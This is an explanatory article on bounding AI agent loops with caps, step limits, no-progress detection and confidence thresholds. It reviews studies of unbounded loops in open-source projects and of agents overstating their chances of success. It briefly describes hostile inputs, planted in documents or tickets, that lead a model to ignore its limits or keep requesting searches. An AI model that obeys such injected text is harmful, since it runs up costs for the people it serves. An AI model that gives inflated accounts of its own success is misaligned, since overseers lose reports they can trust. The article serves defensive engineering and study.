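The cap also depends on how the software identifies a session. LiteLLM groups calls by an identifier that the caller sends, so a program that uses a new identifier for every retry gets a new $5 each time. The counters expire after an hour by default, so an agent that waits a long time for a tool, or keeps repeating a refused call, could regain its full budget.

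Time limits also may not stop a loop on time. Jones's *AgentExecutor execution time limit (#2399)* added one to LangChain's older executor because iterations vary so much in length. A timer can interrupt asynchronous code as soon as the time is up, but in synchronous code the software checks the clock only after each iteration, so a sixty-second limit won't interrupt a tool call that hangs for an hour.

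A spending alert does not stop an agent by itself. Suppose the invoice agent has an alert at $5 but no cap, and gets stuck at 2 a.m. It takes a step every five seconds, at about five cents a step, and the bookkeeper reads the alert at 8 a.m. By then the agent has taken more than 4,000 steps and spent over $200, even if the growing history hasn't made later steps more expensive. A $5 cap would have ended the run at about that amount.

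*AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists loops that spend money before alerts fire as a common mistake. It also warns against putting a limit only in the model's instructions, because a hostile input may lead the model to ignore it. AWS recommends enforcing limits at a gateway outside the application, which rejects requests over the limit regardless of what the model writes. AWS sells such a gateway, but the reasoning also applies to a free one.

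### Combining a step limit, a threshold and a budget

AWS recommends that every agent have a maximum number of iterations, a confidence threshold and a token budget for each session. Unlike the threshold in the invoice agent, this one ends the loop early, when the agent is confident enough in its answer to stop revising it. AWS argues that a fixed number of iterations is a poor substitute for this threshold, because it wastes steps on easy tasks and cuts off hard ones.

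An overconfident agent would end this loop too soon, and neither of the other two limits would prevent that. AWS therefore advises basing the threshold on measured quality instead of self-reported confidence, and having a separate model score the agent's decisions.

AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines* is less strict. It allows an agent to stop when it is confident in its output, when a critique step finds nothing to revise, or when a deterministic validator passes the output. A deterministic validator is ordinary code that checks the output against fixed rules, such as the ban on using one payment to settle two invoices. Unlike the agent's confidence or another model's score, it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

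The same page recommends a separate iteration limit for each class of task, high enough that only runs with something badly wrong reach it. A limit that suits open-ended research would be wasteful for a simple lookup. The software should record how many iterations each run took and why it ended. According to AWS, a rise in the average number of iterations is often the earliest sign that a prompt or tool has got worse, and usually comes before any visible rise in cost or delay. Developers can also use these records to raise the limits that legitimate tasks keep hitting and lower those that no task comes near.

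When an agent runs out of time or retries, AWS recommends returning a partial answer with its gaps marked, an answer with its uncertainty stated, or a clear message that the task could not be completed. For the invoice agent, a partial answer would list the invoices it had matched and those still open. AWS gives no measurements to support any of this advice, so it is engineering opinion, though a company can easily test much of it on its own runs.

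### Detecting a lack of progress

An iteration limit lets a stuck agent waste every remaining step. No-progress detection is meant to stop it sooner. Jewells, in *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, described middleware that ends a run when the agent calls the same tool with the same parameters and gets the same result. In the invoice agent, a slightly more tolerant version would need only a few lines after each tool call:

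```
key = (tool, parameters, result)
seen[key] = seen.get(key, 0) + 1
if seen[key] == 3:
    return hand_over(history, "no progress")
```

Jewells reported that the middleware worked for most agents but also stopped some that repeated a call on purpose, to verify something or make an incremental update. The invoice agent could have the same problem. If it checks the bank record every few minutes for a pending transfer, it makes the same call and gets the same result until the money arrives. The detector would end the run although nothing was wrong.

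It would also miss the loop in the invoice example, because the agent tried a different spelling each time it searched for the ninth payment, so the parameters kept changing. A detector that compared only the results would have caught this loop, since every search found nothing. But it might also stop an agent that sensibly looks in several places before reporting a payment as missing.

The reply to Jewells recommends capping the number of calls to each tool separately, with exemptions for tools that naturally repeat. The invoice agent might be allowed thirty bank searches but only three e-mails. Developers who still want to detect duplicates can have the software warn the model instead of ending the run. As the RADAgent runs showed, a warning often works, but a hard limit is still needed in case it fails.

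### How nested limits multiply

Suppose an outer agent may take 10 steps, and on each step it can give a task to an inner agent that may take 25 steps. Together, these limits allow the inner agents 10 × 25 = 250 model calls, in addition to the outer agent's own 10. If the outer agent can start four inner agents on each step, the inner agents can make 1,000 calls.

Retries multiply the total again. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer wanted an outer agent to catch the error when an inner agent reached its limit, and perhaps retry with different parameters. With up to three attempts per task, the 250 inner calls can become 750.

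When valtahomes asked *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, a reply suggested LangGraph's recursion limit as a hard cap on the whole run. That limit counts super-steps of the outer graph, and when an inner agent runs as a tool, its whole run takes up only one. The outer limit therefore caps how often the outer agent can delegate, and each inner agent still needs its own limit.

A shared budget avoids the multiplication. If every agent adds its spending to the same counter and checks that counter before each model call, total spending on a $5 budget stays at about $5 however deeply the agents are nested. The counter also has to keep its value across restarts, or the total starts to multiply again.

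### A search for loops without limits

Hou and colleagues wrote IAL-Scan to learn what developers leave out. The program analyses source code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", their name for a path that can lead back to the same model calls, tools or agents indefinitely because no effective limit covers it. They ran the program on 6,549 public Python projects on GitHub, which contained 33.4 million lines of code. All were applications built with one of eight frameworks, and they excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

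A text search for `while True` would miss many such loops. In LangGraph, a loop may consist of two edges, one from the model to the tools and one back. In AutoGen, two agents that keep answering each other form a loop. IAL-Scan therefore first translates each project into a common description of its model and tool calls, additions to the history, conditions for continuing, exits and limits. It has rules for connections that a framework makes implicitly, such as the one between a tool registered in one place and the agent that calls it from another.

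IAL-Scan then joins these elements into a graph and searches for strongly connected components, which are groups in which every element can be reached from every other. Each contains a cycle that an agent might repeat. IAL-Scan keeps a cycle if the agent can enter it and if repeating it uses costly calls or lengthens the history. It discards ordinary repetition, such as reading a long list page by page.

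For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies the condition that keeps it going and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Limits from framework defaults or configuration files count. A limit on an inner agent inside an unlimited outer loop doesn't count, and neither does an exit that the model's output controls. Hou and colleagues assume that a hostile user can influence that output through a document or a support ticket, for example with text that makes the model request another search on every pass.

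This analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then checked the relevant code for each candidate and discarded those it classified as harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently and agreed on 94.6%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits that IAL-Scan had trouble recognising because of where they were placed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

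The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is unknown because nobody knows how many cases IAL-Scan missed. The researchers looked for missed cases by giving the same task to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and to a model that read the files one at a time. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures and the model found 23, under tight limits on time or input. They also flagged 239 other places in the code, seven of which were real failures that IAL-Scan had missed. This check covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, not the other 6,285.

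The filtering by GPT-5.5 adds some uncertainty. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and three other models kept between 41 and 54. The published total comes from the run that kept 68.

### Where the limits were missing

The confirmed failures fall into six patterns:

| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
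| Retries after a failed call or check | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that lead back into the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Work sent back by a runner, another agent or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Retries account for the most failures, which suggests that developers limit the main loop more reliably than the code that handles its errors. LangGraph projects had 23 failures, AutoGen projects had 22, CrewAI and OpenAI Agents SDK projects had four each, and projects using Google's Agent Development Kit had three. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show which framework is riskier. CrewAI and the OpenAI SDK both offer limits, but these only stop the loops they cover.

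One of the failures is in an assistant published by the chip maker NVIDIA. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```
while True:
    reply = model(state)
    if not reply.tool_calls and is_empty(reply):
        state.messages += ["Respond with a real output."]
    else:
        return reply
```

The loop handles empty replies. If the model writes text or requests a tool, the `else` branch returns the reply, normally on the first pass. If the reply is empty, the code adds an instruction to the history and calls the model again. If a fault at the provider makes every reply empty, the code never reaches `return`, and each call sends a longer history than the last.

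The loop would probably pass any test with a working model, which may be why such code survives. LangGraph's limit wouldn't stop it either if the function ran as a node, because LangGraph would count the whole loop as one super-step, whether the code called the model once or ten thousand times. The loop needs a limit of its own:

```
for attempt in range(3):
    reply = model(state)
    if reply.tool_calls or not is_empty(reply):
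        return reply
    state.messages += ["Respond with a real output."]
raise EmptyReplyError
```

After three empty replies, this version raises an error, which the software around it can treat as fatal and hand to a person.

In another project, bisheng, the loop is inside the code that connects the agent to a model. When the model requests a web search, this code adds the request to the history and calls the model again, for as long as the model keeps requesting searches. The whole loop looks like a single model call to the rest of the program. A planner in a third project, LiteRAG, requests plans from the model until it gets one it can read and accept. It ignores the errors from unreadable plans and has no limit on attempts.

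Hou and colleagues confirmed these failures by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often the loops keep running unchecked in use. Most probably end after a pass or two, since models usually produce a usable reply. "Failure" here means a missing safeguard, and evidence of actual losses would have to come from incident reports.

IAL-Scan also leaves out agents that have a limit but keep acting without making progress, because source code alone doesn't show whether an agent is making progress. The invoice agent would pass because it has a forty-step limit, even though it spent the last eighteen of those steps on fruitless searches.

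Hou and colleagues recommend that application developers limit every run, every retry path and the size of the history. They also want frameworks to do more, such as setting a default budget wherever their own features create a loop, passing that budget on to nested agents, and warning developers about any cycle without a limit.

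## Experiments on step and token limits

Researchers can measure how many runs a limit stops that would have succeeded, which source code doesn't show, by running the same agent on the same tasks under different limits. The best controlled of these experiments, by Nabi and colleagues, also tests whether telling the agent about its limit helps.

### Enforcing a budget and announcing it

Nabi and colleagues had two open models repair short Python programs in 5,835 runs. Most of the evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter coding model working on 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a collection of faulty functions with hidden tests. At each step the model wrote a complete corrected program. The software ran it and returned only the number of tests it passed. A run could last at most ten steps.

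The budget covered all the tokens the model read or wrote. The researchers set it as a multiple of the tokens used in one attempt, and the medium cap on these tasks was 1,532 tokens, or about two attempts. They had first tried a rule based on percentiles, but its medium cap was too low for even one call to the model on seven of eleven trial tasks.

At the medium cap they compared five versions of the experiment, with four runs per task and so 544 runs per version:

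| Budget enforced? | Added sentence | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The silent cap lowered the share of runs solved by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per solved run about twelvefold. Under this cap, 291 runs solved their task and the cap stopped the other 253. In the other two capped versions, the cap also stopped every run that didn't solve its task.

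The size of the saving depends on a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens that applied even to the "uncapped" runs. Of those 544 runs, 136 reached the ceiling, and they must have used most of the tokens in that version. With a lower ceiling, the uncapped agent would have used far fewer tokens and the saving would have been smaller. Most of the saving therefore came from ending hopeless runs early.

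The uncapped agent solved 109 more runs than the silently capped one and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 for each additional success. A higher cap might keep many of those successes while using far fewer tokens than no cap. On a smaller set of 18 programs, the model solved 63.0% of runs with a budget for one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

### Why the placebo matters

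Stating the budget raised the share of solved runs from 53.5% to 57.9%, a gain of 4.4 points with an interval from 0.7 to 8.1. Without the version containing the unrelated sentence, readers would have wrongly concluded that agents work better when they know their budget.

But the placebo, a sentence of similar length saying the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations, raised the share to 60.7%. The share was 2.8 points lower with the budget stated than with the placebo, with an interval for the difference from −6.2 to +0.7. Stating the budget therefore probably adds less than one point beyond the benefit of an unrelated sentence.

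It isn't clear why an unrelated sentence should help. Any added text changes what a model is likely to write next, and that may be the whole explanation, but the placebo's mention of an evaluation may also have had an effect. Nabi and colleagues tried only one placebo, so they can't separate the two explanations. If the mention of an evaluation did help, the budget sentence would compare better with a more neutral placebo.

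Stating a tight budget had appeared to give a gain of 7.4 points on the smaller set of programs, but a larger test on the 136 tasks showed a change of −4.2 points, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. When the software reported the remaining tokens at every step, the model solved 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% when it showed an unrelated line instead. Adding advice to plan within the budget gave 56.5%, and adding a warning that an overrun would end the attempt gave 54.3%. The countdown and the new wordings had only 138 runs each, so those tests could have missed a moderate effect.

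The bigger limitation is that the model could do little with the information. Each step was already a complete attempt, so the model had no search to cut short and no finished work to submit sooner. It could save tokens only by writing less. A budget for two attempts is also far tighter than the limits on most agents.

The experiment also doesn't show how stronger models would react to a cap. The second model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11.1% of runs without a cap and none with one, which leaves nothing to compare. The team had originally planned to run the main test on frontier models working on whole code repositories, but had no budget for cloud computing.

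### When more steps help

Agents that work on whole repositories have to find the right file before they can fix anything, so one might expect them to gain more from extra steps. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested this on 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Their agent worked without a guide to the project, with a general guide, or with a refined guide that their software had improved by trying it out on invented bugs. The table shows the share of problems solved:

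| Step limit | No guide | General guide | Refined guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 27.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 200 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

Without a guide, eight times as many steps used 2.3 times as many tokens and did not improve results. The variation in that column is probably due to chance. The figures for 200 steps are averages of four trials, which ranged from 22.8% to 27.8% without a guide, and the lower limits had only one trial each.

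The result was flat even though between 44% and 68% of runs with a 25-step limit used every step. The agent without a guide produced most of its patches within the first 25 steps and only 4.0% of them after step 100. It spent the rest of a long run exploring. The model could also process only about 16,000 tokens at a time, which may have made it hard to build on earlier discoveries.

The agent used its time better with the refined guide, which recommended reproducing the bug, tracing it to the responsible file and only then changing the code. With this guide, 12.6% of the patches came after step 100, and they were correct about as often as the earlier ones. But the longer procedure needed a higher limit. At 50 steps the refined guide did worse than the general one, apparently because many runs ended before the agent got to the repair.

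When the agent ran out of steps, the software prompted the model to write a patch in a single reply. Only five of the 96 testable patches from this fallback were correct. The fallback in the original ReAct work did far better on Wikipedia questions, perhaps because a model can often answer those from memory.

In *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that edit three-dimensional scenes, raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps increased the overall score by 12.0 to 27.7 points out of 100, depending on the model. The gains varied widely across the five tasks included in the score. The average gain was 51.3 points when the agent had to work out where a picture was taken from. When it had to reproduce how an object opens and closes, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1.

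In the picture task, the agent places a virtual camera, looks at the resulting view and adjusts the camera until the view matches. It can see how far off each attempt is, which is probably why further steps are so useful. The agent can also make such comparisons when rebuilding furniture from scratch, but more steps raised scores on that task by only 2.7 to 8.8 points. Agents often replaced detailed furniture with simple shapes, and more steps may not help a model that can't build the right shape. Some of the overall gain may also come from runs that had no valid answer at step 10, since a missing answer scores zero.

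In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chains of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers. Success improved when the limit rose from 5 to 10 tool calls, but hardly changed between 10 and 15. Failures at the limit fell sharply with the first increase and slightly with the second. The remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading figures or not using evidence the agent had found earlier.

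A higher limit therefore helps if the old one stopped many runs and those runs were still making progress. The five-call limit in EpiBench seems to have met both conditions. In the coding experiment, the 25-step limit stopped many runs, but without a guide they weren't getting closer to a solution. In EpiBench, a limit of 10 calls left few runs that a higher limit could help. So a developer has to count the runs that hit the limit, and also let some of them continue to see how many succeed.

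Measuring the value of a step requires changing the limit for the same agent. Comparing different agents by the number of steps they use isn't enough, because an agent may take many steps when it is checking its work or when it is stuck. Among the eleven model configurations that Zhao and colleagues tested, those that used more of their allowance tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, which used 83% of its allowance, scored 48.9, and GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort, which used 33%, scored 48.7.

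### Testing a spending cap on old runs

Spending caps have the same effect, but the model's price also matters. In *TESTEVO-BENCH*, Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) let coding agents spend about $3 per task on writing or updating tests for a program that had changed. With a $1 cap, the success rate of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at writing new tests falls from 70.6% to 44.2%. The same model in SWE-agent falls from 59.5% to 18.8%. Agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro lose much less, which means fewer of their successful runs cost more than $1.

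Wang and colleagues estimated the results under a $1 cap by taking the runs with the $3 budget and counting every one that cost more than $1 as a failure, without rerunning the agents. This is a reasonable estimate if an agent isn't told about the cap, since it then can't adjust to it. The estimate may be slightly too pessimistic, because an agent may already have written a working test when the cap stops it. An agent that is told about the cap might also find a cheaper way to work.

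Zhao and colleagues likewise scored checkpoints from existing runs. The method is also useful for companies, because they can compare many limits using one set of logs, without paying for new runs.

### Evidence in favour of telling the agent

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed a coding agent 120 commands for each task and showed it after every command how many it had used. They added this counter because agents otherwise tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

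The team observed this while setting up a benchmark, and it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. They report no comparison with a placebo, so an unrelated reminder might have worked just as well.

The counter may still have helped Ma's agents, even though the announcements in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues didn't help. Ma's agents explored a large project before they wrote the required file, and a task without that file failed all its tests. Such an agent can use a counter to decide when to stop reading and start writing. The program-repair model didn't have to make that decision, because it submitted a full program at every step.

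Commands are also easier for an agent to count than tokens, so it can plan how to use the ones it has left. Nabi and colleagues note that models can't reliably estimate their own token use, and suggest repeating the experiment with a limit on the number of rounds.

Rewarding a model during training for good work within budgets of different sizes might make a stated budget more useful. Neither team tested this, since both changed only the text the model reads. Nabi and colleagues cite research in which a token budget in the prompt shortened a model's written reasoning while accuracy stayed almost the same, but that research covers single answers, not agent loops.

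A counter takes almost no effort to add, so a developer whose agent explores too long can try one and compare it with an unrelated line of similar length. However, a counter can't replace an enforced limit.

### Choosing a limit from past runs

The optimal-stopping calculation needs probabilities that few companies know in advance. A log of past runs can take their place. Suppose the company lets its invoice agent take up to 120 steps in each of 200 runs and checks the results. The agent succeeds in 160 runs, and the other 40 reach step 120 without finishing. From the log, the company can work out what lower limits would have done, at five cents a step:

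| Step limit | Successful runs | Total steps | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 3,580 | – |
| 40 | 130 | 5,520 | $1.62 |
| 60 | 148 | 6,704 | $3.29 |
| 80 | 156 | 7,656 | $5.95 |
| 100 | 159 | 8,500 | $14.07 |
| 120 | 160 | 9,304 | $40.20 |

The last column includes the extra steps spent on runs that fail anyway. Going from 80 to 100 steps, for example, adds 844 steps and three successes, so each extra success costs 844 × $0.05 / 3 = $14.07. If a bookkeeper's time to finish a stopped run costs $10, the best limit in the table is 80, which keeps 97.5% of the successes. The original limit of 40 would have cut off 30 of the 160 successful runs. Because later steps cost more, the best limit may be a little lower than 80.

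The log has to come from runs with a generous limit. Under a limit of 40, the company would have seen 130 successes, none longer than 40 steps, so the limit would have looked sufficient. If it then reset the limit every month to cover 95% of the successes it had seen, the limit would keep shrinking. Letting a random sample of runs continue past the limit avoids this.

The company should also count only results it has checked, and it needs enough of them, because with twenty successful runs the top 5% is a single run.

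A new model or new instructions can make an old limit useless. When Shepard and Albrecht gave one model the guides they had tuned for another, its average run grew from 39 to 81 steps. Runs that reached the 200-step limit rose from 11 to 83 out of 500, and solved problems fell from 135 to 66. The new instructions were the problem, so raising the limit would have been the wrong response. This supports AWS's advice to treat a rise in the average number of steps as a warning.

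When a new kind of task has no log from which to set a limit, a trial run can help. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks, varying the task description and using three levels of reasoning effort. When nothing changed between runs, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (the geometric standard deviation). If costs are log-normally distributed, a cap at twice the median would stop only about 1% of such runs.

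Changes in the set-up matter more. Cutting a full description down to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. Increasing the reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the average cost per run from $0.12 to $0.56.

Smékal used one trial run of a new task, which cost 11 cents, to predict what the task would cost with other descriptions and effort levels. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without a trial run. Covering the average cost in 90% of these settings required multiplying the prediction by 1.9. A task predicted to cost $2 would therefore need a cap of at least $3.80, and somewhat more to allow for variation between single runs. But Kimi K3 solved nearly all of these tasks, so harder ones may need a wider margin.

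## Measurements of agents' self-reported confidence

A company can set a step limit from its own logs, but a confidence threshold needs a probability from the model. Researchers were already asking models for such probabilities when most models only answered questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. That year, Lin, Hilton and Evans also found that the confidence models put into words was informative. But Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues note in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) that stated confidence tends to be much higher than accuracy, citing work by Tian and colleagues in 2023 and by Xiong and colleagues soon after.

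Most of that research concerned single answers. An agent has to predict the result of a long series of actions, which may depend on files it hasn't opened yet and tools that may fail.

### Before and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested agents' predictions of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. It could read and search the code but not run or change it.

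The estimates made after the work averaged 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The table compares them with estimates made before the work and with those of a reviewer that had instructions to look for bugs:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
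| Overconfidence after a search for bugs | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Claude's estimates after the work had an AUROC of 0.55, meaning they ranked a working patch above a broken one only slightly more often than chance. Gemini's estimates after the work clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked. In the ordinary review after the work, a rule that accepted every patch with at least 70% confidence would have accepted 72% of the failed ones.

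Asking several models would have offered little protection. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues reject the idea that models are overconfident mainly because they favour their own work. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT did report more confidence in its own patches (74% on average) than in Gemini's (51%). But Gemini reported less confidence in its own patches (72%) than in GPT's (91%), and every combination was overconfident.

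### Why seeing the solution may not help

For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the later reviewer had seen the patch. The differences in AUROC were 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none is statistically significant. Claude's 95% interval for AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

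Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent couldn't be sure of the exact name the underlying browser engine used for the setting. After the work, the reviewer described the code as sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

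The evidence for this explanation is thin, though it fits that example. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which leaves little room to rank tasks by difficulty, so its small advantage means little. If a plausible patch were the problem, an instruction to look for faults should also have restored the better ranking, but it did so for Claude and not for GPT.

Combining the two estimates again shows that better ranking can come with worse calibration. When the researchers took the higher estimate for each task, GPT had its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its worst overconfidence, 0.44. Taking the lower estimate reduced overconfidence to 0.29 but ranked the tasks only about as well as the later estimate alone.

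### Falling confidence during a run

An agent that noticed a failure as it developed could hand over before spending the rest of its budget. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had the second agent read the record of each run at three points and estimate its chance of success:

| | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
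| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It fell by about the same amount whether the run later succeeded or failed, so the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points. Claude's confidence dropped by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so a larger drop was, if anything, weakly associated with success.

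A rule that hands over to a human when confidence falls below 30% would therefore have interrupted many of Claude's good runs along with its bad ones. A developer could also mistake the drop in GPT's overconfidence for learning. It fell from 0.32 to 0.12 between the first and last of these points, but GPT's AUROC was 0.53 at both. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its estimates were still 45 percentage points too high at the last point.

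A live system couldn't use these exact points anyway, since it doesn't know how many steps a run will take until the run ends.

### A reviewer that looks for bugs

The reviewer's instructions made a larger difference. The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. This roughly doubled the work per patch, from 12.7 steps and $0.23 to 23.4 steps and $0.52.

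In one task, a patch added a new book identifier to the fields that the Open Library website requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer reported 85% confidence in the patch, which failed. The bug-finding reviewer read further, found that another function would leave the identifier out of the response, and reported 25% confidence.

Across all tasks, the new prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. The reviewer might have found real faults and lowered its estimates mainly for broken patches, or the prompt might have lowered every estimate. In the second case, the company could get the same benefit by raising its threshold.

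Kaddour and colleagues separated these possibilities by subtracting the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary one for each patch, and averaging the difference for working and broken patches separately:

| | Average drop for working patches | Average drop for broken patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

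GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly. Platt scaling, a simple formula fitted to the results, corrected them far better than the bug-finding prompt did, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. But because the estimates rank patches so weakly, the corrected ones probably all lie close to the 35% average and don't help in choosing which patches to review.

Gemini's and Claude's confidence dropped more on broken patches than on working ones, as it should if the reviewer found real faults, but chance could explain either difference (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The prompt looks worth 29 cents a patch for these two models, although their improved estimates were still 40 and 20 points too high, respectively.

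### Contracts with a penalty for failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta act on their overconfidence, which might otherwise be harmless. The researchers first asked each model to estimate, before any attempt, its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They warned each model in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. They also switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task there before giving its estimate.

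All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, and several of them ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts, one after another. Each contract offered $1 for solving a BigCodeBench task and charged $1 for failing. The model could accept or decline, and its earlier contracts and results stayed in its history. The researchers built 512 such sequences from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed, so that a contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. (They adjusted the tasks for two models released later.)

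If a model accepts a share s of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

$$\frac{s - f}{2}$$

Accepting every contract earns nothing, and so does declining every contract. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents. A model with mediocre judgement that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents, but this requires declining about half of all contracts.

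GPT-4.1 kept its high estimates and high acceptance rate through all nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses and by the fifth contract accepted about half. Its profits rose because it accepted fewer contracts, although its AUROC, which measures how well it could tell good contracts from bad ones, did not improve. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also earned much more with experience. Yet every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%, even after a history in which it could not complete about half the contracts.

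### Decisions that fit the estimates

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether each model's decisions made sense given its own estimates. For each level of accumulated profit or loss, they looked for the threshold that best separated the contracts a model had accepted from those it had declined. The thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

The thresholds also show how much risk a model tolerates. At the threshold probability p, a rational player with w dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

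$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where u is the value the player puts on each amount of money. A player who cares only about average profit accepts anything above 50%. One who demands 70% before risking its first dollar behaves as if losing a dollar were 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as winning one is good. All the models turned out to be averse to risk in this sense. Their caution partly made up for their overconfidence, which is why a modest fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates produced a large fall in the contracts it accepted.

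The estimates were therefore the weak point. A model that believes it has an 85% chance of success is right to accept an even bet, but it loses money because its estimate is wrong. If a company sets a confidence threshold in its software, the threshold is likely to fail on the same cases as a model that decides when to ask for help.

The model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same line of text. It would be odd for a model to decline just after writing "85%", so some of the agreement may come from the format. The experiment shows that the estimates and decisions agree, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates caused the decisions.

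### Estimates after every tool call

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 whole coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and stated their chance of success after each call. Unlike in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the agent doing the work made the estimate.

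All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Confidence first rose quickly on tasks that the agents went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the failures, but then it slowly rose on the failures too. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when the researchers asked them to look back at the finished work. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better at the end than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before each action did no better than those that didn't.

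Confidence therefore rose during the Sonnet runs and fell during the Claude Opus 4.5 runs. The models and tasks differed, but the set-up may also matter. A separate agent prompted to look for signs of confusion in an unfinished record has reason to be doubtful, while an agent that has just made progress may find reasons to be hopeful. In both experiments, the direction of the change was a weak indicator of the result.

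### Comparison with a step counter

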